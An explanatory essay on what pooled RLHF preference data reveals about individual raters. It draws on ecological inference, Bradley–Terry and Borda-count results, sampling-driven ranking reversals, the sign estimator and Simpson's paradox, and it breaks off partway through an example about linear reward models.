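# What pooled human preference data can and cannot reveal about individual raters' values

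## Pooled preference data and the problem of ecological inference

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human judgment, using a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, who are often paid contractors, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to guide further training. Raters often disagree with one another, but developers tend to merge their choices into one dataset that does not show who made which.

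Pooled data of this kind show how a crowd chose, but it is much less clear what they show about any one rater, or about raters from one country or political camp. Political scientists have faced the same problem for decades. Because US ballots are secret, an analyst who wants to know how Black and white citizens voted has vote totals for each precinct (the smallest area that reports its own count) and census figures on who lives there, but nothing that links the two. Inferring how individuals or groups behave from such totals is called ecological inference. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, traces the name to the late 1800s and explains that figures for a county or district are called "ecological" because they describe people's environment. He also warns that no method, including his own, will be precisely accurate every time, because the information about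 individuals is missing.

### From the rater's screen to the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents each step in building InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. A contractor saw a prompt with four to nine responses and ranked them. Each ranking was then split into pairs, giving 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. For every pair, the training formula uses the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. It doesn't include which contractor ranked them, so the rater's identity is lost at this step.

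OpenAI knew which contractor had ranked which responses but did not train its models on the contractors' identities. Ouyang and colleagues needed a record of each person's work for one experiment, in which they split the contractors into five groups, trained on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out contractors 69.6% of the time. Other projects keep no record of who made each choice. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for a small check on 150 pairs of responses, reports human labels only in aggregate, with no names or demographic traits collected. Someone who has only the merged choices cannot tell whether the raters' identities were recorded.

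The merged choices go into a reward model, a model that learns from comparisons to give each response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as a standard assumption of the field. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

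Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the difference between scores matters. The scores therefore have no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scale until answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

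Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses, A and B, and 70 choose A. The calculation then contains 70 identical terms for the choices of A and 30 identical terms for the choices of B. Swapping any two raters doesn't change the result, so the calculation retains only the number of choices on this pair and the pooled share, which is the fraction of those choices that favor one response (here, 70% for A). It doesn't retain whether the 30 raters who chose B were also the dissenters on the next pair.

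InstructGPT's method retains a little information about rater identity, since all the pairs from one ranking came from one person. Ouyang and colleagues kept those pairs together in training, but only to stop the model from overfitting, and the formula still averages over them. Nothing connects a contractor's ranking on one prompt with the same contractor's ranking on another.

### Whose preference, and from what data

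The question of what raters prefer can be about the whole population, a group or one person. A group here means raters who share an observed trait, such as country or political leaning. A hidden type, by contrast, is an unrecorded set of raters whom a model infers to have similar preferences.

The population average has more than one meaning. It can mean the share of pooled judgments that favor each response in a pair. It can also mean average utility, which is how much raters value a response on average. Average utility can rank responses differently from the Borda count, which is a response's average chance of being preferred to an alternative drawn from the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows this with polling data.

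The natural way to model individual raters is to give each one a separate set of scores. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) do this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each person. They contrast this with "anonymous RLHF", their term for the usual practice of pooling everyone's feedback.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a model writes text that disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give that group's preferences more weight. To do so, developers need an estimate of the group's preferences, which the pooled average does not provide.

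What we can infer from preference data depends on which information the dataset retains. The table shows what each kind of data can determine, given many choices on the same pair and no further assumptions about raters' behavior.

| Kind of data | What it records | Pooled share | A group's preference | One rater's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous choices | Prompt, preferred response, rejected response | Yes | No | No |
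| Batches with known composition | Totals for a set of comparisons, and the share of choices each group made | Yes | Only within a range | No |
| Choices with group labels | Each choice, with the rater's group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choices with rater IDs | Each choice, with a code for the rater | Yes | Only if the rater's traits are on file | Yes, if that rater answers often enough |

A batch here is a set of comparisons for which only the totals and the mix of groups are known. It might be one week's work from one labeling company, delivered with a breakdown by country. The composition is the share of the batch's choices that each group made. Rater IDs are the most informative of the four, though an ID only links a person's choices together and doesn't show where that person lives or how they vote.

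Even a complete record of someone's choices is only evidence of their values, and how good that evidence is varies from task to task. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of raters who must pick the more "helpful" response. One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and they may choose differently only because they interpreted the question differently. Other raters have no opinion and answer anyway, or would answer differently next month. Ouyang and colleagues add that their contractors expressed their preferences in a paid job with written instructions, and they decline to equate the result with "human values." Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better, and their doubts concern contested, value-laden comparisons.

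### Robinson's literacy figures

The classic warning against inferring facts about individuals from group totals comes from the sociologist Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. He used the 1930 US census to measure the correlation between race and illiteracy among people aged ten and over. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

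Among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. Most people in both groups could read, but about 16% of Black Americans could not, compared with under 3% of white Americans. Robinson then recalculated the correlation using only the percentages of Black and illiterate people in each area. It rose to 0.773 across the 48 states and to 0.946, nearly a straight-line relationship, across the Census Bureau's nine divisions.

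Those figures at least have the same sign, but the figures for immigrants did not. Foreign-born people were more often illiterate than the native-born (roughly 10% against 3%), and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 among individuals. It was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across divisions, so someone with only the area figures would have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. The area correlations were probably negative because immigrants had mostly settled in parts of the country where few people of any origin were illiterate.

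The gap arises, Robinson explained, because the correlation among individuals depends on the inner cells of a table, such as the numbers of illiterate Black and white people, while the correlation among areas depends only on the row and column totals. Many different sets of inner cells add up to the same totals. New England had 76,000 Black residents in the age range and 244,000 illiterate people of both races. Given only those totals, the number of illiterate Black residents could be anything from zero to 76,000. The census count was 4,000. Robinson concluded that area correlations cannot substitute for individual ones.

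Robinson's comparison of states with divisions also matters for anyone who splits preference data into batches. He showed that merging small areas into large ones tends to strengthen the correlation, even though no one's literacy changes. Similarly, an analyst who merges weekly batches into monthly ones may find a stronger pattern in the same set of choices.

The mistake is easy to make with votes too. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, use the example of George Wallace, a segregationist who ran for president as a third-party candidate in 1968. In South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes. In North Carolina they gave him more, because white support for him was higher where more Black people lived. County totals don't separate votes by race, so they could suggest that Black voters in North Carolina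 supported Wallace. But in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported choosing him. Researchers could spot the error only because they had this survey and because everyone knew what Wallace stood for. When they find a strange pattern across batches of chatbot comparisons, they may have neither a survey nor that kind of background knowledge.

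### What unlimited data would settle

More data resolves only some kinds of uncertainty. A standard test, which *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies to reward learning, is to ask what an infinite dataset would reveal. A quantity is point-identified if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine its exact value. It is partially identified if unlimited data would only narrow it to a range of values.

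Take a pair on which 60% of all choices favor A, with two groups making half the choices each:

- The pooled share is point-identified: it is 60%.
- Group 1's share is partially identified: it lies between 20% and 100%.

The share of group 1 that chose A is lowest if everyone in group 2 chose A. Group 2 then accounts for 50 of the 60 percentage points, and group 1 supplies the other 10 out of a possible 50, or 20%. The share is highest, at 100%, if everyone in group 1 chose A. Duncan and Davis calculated ranges of this sort for census tables in 1953. If we didn't know that each group made half the choices, group 1's share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

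In general, for two groups,

batch's pooled share = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₂

where c is the fraction of the choices that came from group 1, and p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of each group's choices that favor A. The analyst knows the left-hand side and c. That leaves one equation with two unknowns. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, point out that collecting more precincts does not help by itself, since each new precinct brings one more equation and two more unknowns.

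Knowing how many members of one group voted for one candidate, however, can be enough to work out the other counts. In one of Cho and Manski's examples, a precinct has 150 Black voters and 350 white voters, and the Democrat gets 300 votes. If 100 of those votes came from Black voters, subtraction shows that the Democrat got 200 white votes and the Republican got 50 Black and 150 white votes. Without such a count, the analyst has to add assumptions to get a single answer. Cho and Manski order the methods by how much they assume, from those that assume nothing and return a range to those that assume a lot and return one number. The single number is more useful than a range if the assumptions hold, but it is misleading otherwise.

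Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when raters must pick one of two responses and nobody records who they are, the overall lean toward one response is point-identified, but the amount of lasting disagreement between raters is in general only partially identified.

### Precincts and batches

The election problem closely matches the one in preference data. Precincts correspond to batches, racial groups to rater groups, and votes to choices between two responses. The secret ballot corresponds to the lack of a column identifying the rater. Researchers who study preference data can therefore borrow from many existing methods. Kuriwaki and McCartan count more than twenty sets of authors who have proposed techniques since King's book, and US litigants routinely use such techniques in Voting Rights Act cases to argue about whether voting splits along racial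 lines.

Election analysts cannot find out who cast each ballot, but AI developers can often tell which rater made each choice by keeping the column of rater IDs in their data.

In other respects, the comparison with election data makes preference data look more informative than it is. Election analysts can usually get each precinct's composition from the census. Preference datasets often come with no information about composition, or with one loose description of the whole workforce. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, describe their contractors as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Even exact headcounts would not give the relevant composition, which is each group's share of the choices, because one rater may make thousands of comparisons, while a voter casts only one ballot in a race.

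A bigger problem is the lack of repeated judgments. Everyone in a precinct chooses among the same candidates, so a precinct's total sums up hundreds of answers to one question. InstructGPT's comparison data covered 33,000 prompts, and most comparisons went to a single contractor to save money. When only one person has judged a pair, and only once, the observed pooled share can only be 0% or 100%, which is almost no evidence of how a larger group would split. In a real dataset, the 70% in the earlier example would usually be the reward model's estimate, based on other raters' choices on other prompts, rather than a count of 70 people out of 100.

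## What a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons estimates

Real preference datasets are sparse, but suppose that many raters have compared every pair of responses to a prompt. Suppose also that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities (how much that rater values each response), and that the reward model can give every response whatever score fits best. Only the raters' identities are missing. Even then, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which doesn't generally give the same ranking as average utility and depends partly on which responses the developer sampled.

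### What unlimited pooled choices determine

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat the pooled shares as the basic information in a comparison dataset, whatever process produced the choices. Unlimited data would determine these shares exactly. But if two populations of raters would split the same way on every pair, no method of analysis can use single anonymous choices to tell them apart.

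Fitting a reward model adds the assumption that one score per response can account for all the shares. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the scores whose predicted shares are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often raters compared each pair. If some set of scores reproduces every share exactly, training will find it given unlimited data. Otherwise, the result is a compromise in which errors count for more on pairs that raters compared more often.

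### When one set of scores cannot fit

In the Bradley–Terry model, the shares for some pairs determine the shares for others. If A beats C with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A must beat B with odds of 3 to 2. Pukdee and colleagues show that a single set of scores fits if and only if we can assign each response a positive number so that the odds on any pair equal the ratio of the two numbers.

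Every rater may obey this rule while the crowd breaks it, because pooling averages the raters' probabilities, and the odds of an average are not the average of the odds. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters need not itself be Bradley–Terry. One of the paper's other examples shows how large the failure can be. Two types of rater are equally common and have these utilities:

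| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the pooled choices, A wins 57.5% of its comparisons with C, and B wins 52.0% of its comparisons with C. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, those two shares imply that A should win 55.5% of its comparisons with B. A actually wins 49.8%, so B wins slightly more often, and no set of scores can match all three shares.

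### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation, which is much older than chatbots, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof.

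At the best fit, nudging any one score up or down cannot improve the match with the data. Setting the derivative to zero for response y gives

Borda count of y = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The left side comes from the raters' choices, and the right side is the reward model's prediction of the same quantity. The right side increases with y's own score, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score, even if the Bradley–Terry model does not fit the individual pairs.

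The proof relies on assumptions about how the developer collects the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely to come up. Halpern and colleagues allow some responses to appear more often than others, as long as the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to preserve the result if a response tends to be paired with particular other responses. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models from users' pairwise votes, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

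The result also assumes that data is unlimited and that each response's score can be set freely. A real reward model is a neural network that has to score unfamiliar responses too, so it can only approximate this ideal. Some developers take a majority vote among raters before training and record only the winner, which discards the share of raters who preferred each response. Halpern and colleagues show that the scores then follow a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

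### Three opinions about summary length

An example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows why Borda count and average utility sometimes disagree. Three equally common types of rater judge short, medium and long summaries:

| Rater type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
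| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average utility, and medium summaries have the lowest. But medium beats each of the others in about 50.3% of comparisons, so it has the highest Borda count and the reward model gives it the highest score.

The comparison between medium and long summaries shows why. The raters who love long summaries value them 3 units above medium ones and choose them 95.3% of the time, which is 45.3 points above an even split. Each of the other two types values medium 1 unit above long and chooses it 73.1% of the time, or 23.1 points above even. Together, those two types favor medium by 46.2 points in choices, slightly more than the 45.3 points favoring long, even though they favor it by only 2 units in utility, against 3 for long. Tripling the strength of a preference doesn't triple its effect on choices, because choice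 rates can't exceed 100%.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, state the general problem. Single comparisons from many people reveal the average chance that one response beats another, while the ranking by average utility depends on the average difference in utility, and the two can point in opposite directions. (Repeated comparisons by the same rater can recover the right ranking.)

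The summary example is also awkward because a single Bradley–Terry model fits it perfectly. Short and long tie with each other, so scores of 0 for both and about 0.013 for medium reproduce every pooled share. An analyst who checked the fit would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the raters more or less agree, with a little random noise. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of agreement. It can even result from how someone built the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model fits automatically if the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources, such as a "good" text generator and a "bad" one.

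Medium's lead is only 0.013, so light training against the scores would barely change how often a chatbot writes medium-length summaries. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a small gap can shift a large part of the chatbot's output when developers optimize hard against the scores.

### When strong preferences should count for more

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices, and most of the customers come from high-income families. The high-income customers mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. The low-income minority may need that information to afford college. Including it gives higher average utility, but leaving it out gets a higher Borda count, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

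Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same bias in terms of weights. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that differences between responses follow a bell curve. The standard fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' preferences. A rater's weight falls as their choices become more predictable, so someone who is nearly indifferent gets more weight than someone with firm views.

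Average utility may not always be the better target. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rule that discounts the intensity of preferences offers some protection. But a developer who uses the standard method has adopted such a rule, perhaps without knowing it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. Disagreement then acts like ordinary noise. The summary example breaks this condition because raters agree about medium summaries and disagree only about the other two. Chatbot answers probably often break it too, because some are bland and others divisive. To show where raters disagree, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference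 learning, which fits a spread of scores to each response instead of a single number.

### How the choice of alternatives changes the ranking

A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with and how often. In the earlier example, suppose that the developer samples A and B equally often. The reward model ranks B above A if C makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but A above B if C makes up 4%. The order switches at about 3.7%.

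The ranking of A and B reverses even though no rater has changed their mind. Raters prefer A to C in 57.5% of comparisons and B to C in 52.0%, so A benefits when C appears more often. More data won't prevent the reversal, which happens even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. B has a higher average utility than A throughout.

When all three responses appear equally often, the model ranks A first even though B wins a majority of comparisons against A and against C. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores can rank responses differently from their average utilities even when the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. The ranking also depends on how noisy raters' choices are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that with equal sampling, making every rater noisier (equivalent to halving all the utilities) moves B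 ahead of A.

Developers often sample the responses for comparison from a language model, which may write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Each paraphrase counts as a separate alternative. Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-duplicates can therefore change the scores of other responses, so adding ten rewordings of response C could change whether A ranks above B.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tested whether realistic disagreements are large enough to cause such reversals, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. The paper estimated how much different political groups valued each answer option, calculated the Borda ranking with every option sampled equally, and then looked for other sampling rates that would change the ranking. The ranking changed for 306 questions (20%), and the top option changed for 136. In half the cases, moving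 less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough.

For one question, 5,101 people reported how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, Borda count ranked the third of the four answer options first, although each political group ranked it second or third. Average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. A modest change in sampling rates produced a different Borda winner.

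Some choice of sampling rates could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions. For the rest, the ranking was the same at any rates. The 20% figure doesn't measure how often real datasets produce wrong rankings. Pew's respondents also picked from a list instead of comparing pairs, so the paper had to infer their utilities with a model of choice. Still, the test shows that reversals don't require invented populations with unusual tastes.

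### Why no method can always learn average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method, including the Bradley–Terry fit, can in general extract average utility from pooled choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extended the result to every model in which the chance of a choice varies smoothly with utility.

One of the proofs works by making most raters indifferent. Suppose everyone values A above B by 1 unit, so A wins 73% of comparisons. If instead 90% of raters have no preference and the other 10% value A above B by 10 units, the average difference is still 1 unit, but A wins only about 55% of comparisons. If 99% have no preference and 1% value A above B by 100 units, A wins about 50.5%.

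The same steps work for a population that prefers B by 1 unit. A's share then rises toward 50% from below, while B's average lead stays at 1. As both populations' shares approach 50%, any fixed number of comparisons eventually becomes useless for telling them apart. With more than two responses, we can dilute a population until its choices look like coin flips, whatever its ranking. No method can therefore reliably identify the right ranking for every population from a fixed amount of data, because populations with different rankings can produce nearly indistinguishable choices.

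Even with unlimited data, which would separate 50.5% from 49.5%, pooled comparisons can fail to identify the response with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which a small minority loves one response and gets nothing from the others, while the majority gets a little from every response except that one. With the right group sizes, every pooled share is exactly 50%. The minority's favorite has the highest average utility, but the data would look the same if any other response were the favorite.

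Gölz and colleagues then calculate how costly this ignorance can be. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst possible population. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β measures how reliably raters choose the response they value more. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

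(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Suppose a rater choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34, so in the worst case people get less than half the average utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues prove that another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches this limit. It trains the chatbot on the pooled shares without first reducing them to scores.

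Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. If developers pick the response with the highest score, RLHF's worst-case distortion is above 2.34 but no more than the square of 2.34, about 5.5. Developers usually also keep the trained chatbot close to the original model, and under that constraint the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. If developers draw the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit. These worst cases occur in specially constructed populations, so they don't measure how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

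### The sign estimator

Recovering the population's ordering from pooled choices therefore requires an assumption about how raters disagree. Aouad and colleagues assume that disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every group of raters whose utilities differ from the average in some pattern, an equally large group differs in exactly the opposite pattern.

Under symmetry, if two responses have equal average utility, the disagreements cancel and the pooled share is exactly 50%. If one response has a higher average, its share is above 50%. The majority on each pair therefore prefers the response with the higher average utility, though the size of the majority may be misleading.

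The sign estimator uses only the direction. It fits scores whose order agrees with as many of the recorded choices as possible. Because it ignores how far apart the scores are, it ranks the responses but does not estimate the size of the gaps between them. An exact count of agreements is hard to optimize, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation. The method needs no rater identities, and developers can use it by changing one formula in their existing training code.

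It succeeds on the example with responses A, B and C. The two types are equally common, so their departures from the average are equal and opposite, and symmetry holds. The pooled majorities give the order B, A, C, which matches the ranking by average utility however often C appears. But B wins only 50.2% of its comparisons with A, and it would take roughly 225,000 comparisons of that pair to put B's share two standard errors from 50%.

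The sign estimator fails on the summary example. Two types of rater give short summaries a utility of 0 and one gives them 4, so the utilities are not symmetric around their average of 1.33. A majority prefers medium summaries to each alternative, so the sign estimator also ranks medium first.

The sign estimator doesn't solve Aouad and colleagues' own opening example either, where 70% of users prefer one response by 1 unit and 30% prefer the other by a much larger amount. The first response wins more than half of the choices however strongly the minority feels, and the sign estimator ranks it higher, as the standard method does. The Pell Grant example has the same structure. Symmetry fails when a small group has a lot at stake and nobody on the other side feels as strongly.

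Aouad and colleagues defend the symmetry assumption on the grounds that it covers a standard model in economics, in which tastes follow a bell curve. That isn't evidence that the assumption holds for chatbot raters, and pooled choices can't always test it. A crowd of identical raters with utilities of 0, 0.013 and 0 for the three summary lengths would satisfy symmetry and produce the same shares as the three types of rater who violate it.

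The evidence that the sign estimator helps comes from a simulation. Aouad and colleagues used 200 personas built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. They asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, how likely each persona was to prefer one response over another, for 43,834 pairs from a dataset of chatbot conversations. They estimated each persona's utilities from these probabilities, so they knew the true average. The standard method disagreed with the average persona's ordering on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator disagreed on about 8%. The angle between the estimated and true directions of average preference was 63° with the standard method and 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° is a perfect match. The sign estimator also beat a method that used the personas' identities to sort them into two, three or five hidden types.

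The personas didn't satisfy symmetry exactly, so the estimator seems to work despite some departure from it. They also disagreed only mildly: the chance of choosing a given response differed by an average of 10 percentage points between two personas. The sign estimator's advantage grew in further simulations with stronger disagreement. Those simulations multiplied every persona's departure from the average by the same factor, which makes disagreement larger but not more lopsided.

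## Simpson's paradox: when pooled results reverse every group's preference

Every group of raters may respond better to one style of answer even though another style looks more popular in the pooled choices. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people with confirmed infections died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was higher in China. Italy's patients were older on average, and older patients were more likely to die in both countries.

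### The Berkeley admissions figures

The best-known example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In the fall of 1973, its graduate programs admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) looked for the source of the gap by examining departments separately. After they took departments into account, they found a small bias in favor of women. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reproduces a textbook's figures for the six largest departments:

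| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. The textbook recalculates the totals as if men and women had spread their applications across the departments in the same proportions, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

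The Berkeley admissions data don't quite meet the strict definition, since women were admitted at slightly lower rates than men in departments C and E. *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects* (2015) points out that Bickel and his coauthors called the result a paradox even though the bias did not reverse in every department.

### Two response styles and a common baseline

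The same thing can happen with preference data. Suppose a developer wants to choose between two response styles, A and B, and has raters compare each style with the same baseline response. Two groups of raters do the work:

| | Style A preferred to baseline | Style B preferred to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 720 of 900 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Group 2 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
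| Pooled | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 445 of 1,000 (44.5%) |

Style B has a higher win rate than style A in both groups, but A is far ahead in the pooled data. Group 1 likes both styles much more than group 2 does, and it made 90% of A's comparisons but only 10% of B's. If group 1 had also made 90% of B's comparisons, B would have won 80.5% of them, 5.5 points more than A. The different mix of raters lowers B's pooled win rate by 36 points.

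A reward model trained on the pooled choices would also wrongly rank A above B. With the baseline's score set to 0, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a score of 1.10 and B a score of −0.22, and predicts that A would win 79% of direct comparisons with B. But if each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, B would win about 59% of these comparisons in group 1 and 61% in group 2. As in the summary example, the model fits the pooled data perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

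Direct comparisons of A with B would expose the problem, but a few of them wouldn't correct the ranking. The developer would need to add about 1,565 to the existing data, split evenly between the groups, to bring B's fitted score level with A's.

### Why a single pair cannot reverse

Pooling can't reverse a preference that every group holds about one fixed pair of responses. With any number of groups, the earlier formula for a batch's pooled share becomes

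pooled share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the fraction of a group's choices that favor the first response, and each weight w is that group's share of all the choices on the pair.

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the pooled share is a weighted average of the groups' shares. It can't be lower than the lowest group's share or higher than the highest. If more than half of each group's choices favor a response, more than half of the pooled choices must favor it too.

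The style example obeys this rule. A's pooled share of 75% lies between 30% and 80%, and B's 44.5% lies between 40% and 85%. The reversal appears only when the developer compares one pair's pooled share with another's. If the weights were the same for both pairs, B's pooled lead over A would be

w₁ × (B's lead in group 1) + w₂ × (B's lead in group 2)

and this is positive whenever B leads in both groups. A reversal therefore requires the groups to judge different comparisons, or the same comparisons in different proportions.

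Besides unequal exposure, a reversal requires that the groups differ in how often they prefer the styles to the baseline and that the ranges of the two styles' results overlap. If B's worst group result were better than A's best, no mix of raters could put A ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal, but questions whether this figure tells us much about real data, which researchers can split into groups in many ways.

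### How raters come to see different comparisons

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that, in practice, usually no more than one rater labels each comparison, so developers have to learn about a style from many pairs on different prompts. What they learn depends on which raters judged most of the examples of that style.

Language and expertise both affect which raters judge which comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons in which specialists judged the science, programming and non-English tasks, which make up 54% of the dataset. Assigning code to programmers makes sense, because people who can't program are poor judges of it. But if terse answers are more common in the programming tasks, programmers' tastes will dominate the evidence about terseness.

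Users who write their own prompts also choose which topics they judge, so only people who ask a chatbot about religion will judge its answers about religion. A change of labeling company is another possible cause. A company might be replaced by one in another country just as the developer starts collecting comparisons for a new model. The new model's results would then come mostly from the second company's raters, who may be harder or easier to please.

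Assigning comparisons to raters at random removes the problem in large samples, because each group then makes about the same share of the choices for every style. If each group made half of the comparisons in the style example, A would win 55% and B 62.5%, which is the right order. Random assignment also protects reward models that can give each response any score. With equal exposure, a response's pooled Borda count is a weighted average of its Borda counts in the groups, so if every group's Borda count puts B above A, the fitted scores do too.

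Even with equal exposure, the size of the gap between pooled scores can be misleading. B leads A by 0.31 in the pooled scores, which is less than its lead would be if a model were fitted to each group separately (0.35 in group 1 and 0.44 in group 2). Good and Mittal proved in 1987 that equal exposure prevents this when analysts measure the gap as a difference in percentages, but not when they use log odds, the scale of Bradley–Terry scores.

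Random assignment also works only among raters who can do the task. For example, a developer can randomly assign French prompts among French speakers, but not among all raters. Even where random assignment is possible, it doesn't reveal what any one group prefers.

### When a reward model overrules a unanimous preference

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a trained reward model can score one response below another even when all the raters judge all the pairs and every rater prefers the first response.

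The theorem is about linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of its fixed numerical features. Training changes only the weights. Each rater ranks all the responses by their own weighted sum of the same features. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry training and many other methods with a convex penalty for disagreeing with raters.

The proof constructs an example. It's easier to follow if we call the two features detail and warmth and start with three responses:

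| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two-thirds of the raters value detail and warmth equally, so they rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst. The other third want less detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them C, B, A. Because the two rankings are mirror images, B's best-fitting score is halfway between those of A and C. Moving from C to B adds one unit of detail and one of warmth, while moving from B to A adds only one unit of detail. Both steps raise the score by the same amount, so the fitted weight on warmth must be zero. The weight on detail is positive because the majority wants more of it.

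Now add a response D that is almost identical to C but has slightly less detail and, by twice that amount, more warmth. The majority prefers D to C because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail. The minority prefers D because it has less detail. The reward model counts only the lost detail and ranks D below C. (Ge and colleagues add near-copies of A and B too, so that the new responses barely change the weights.)

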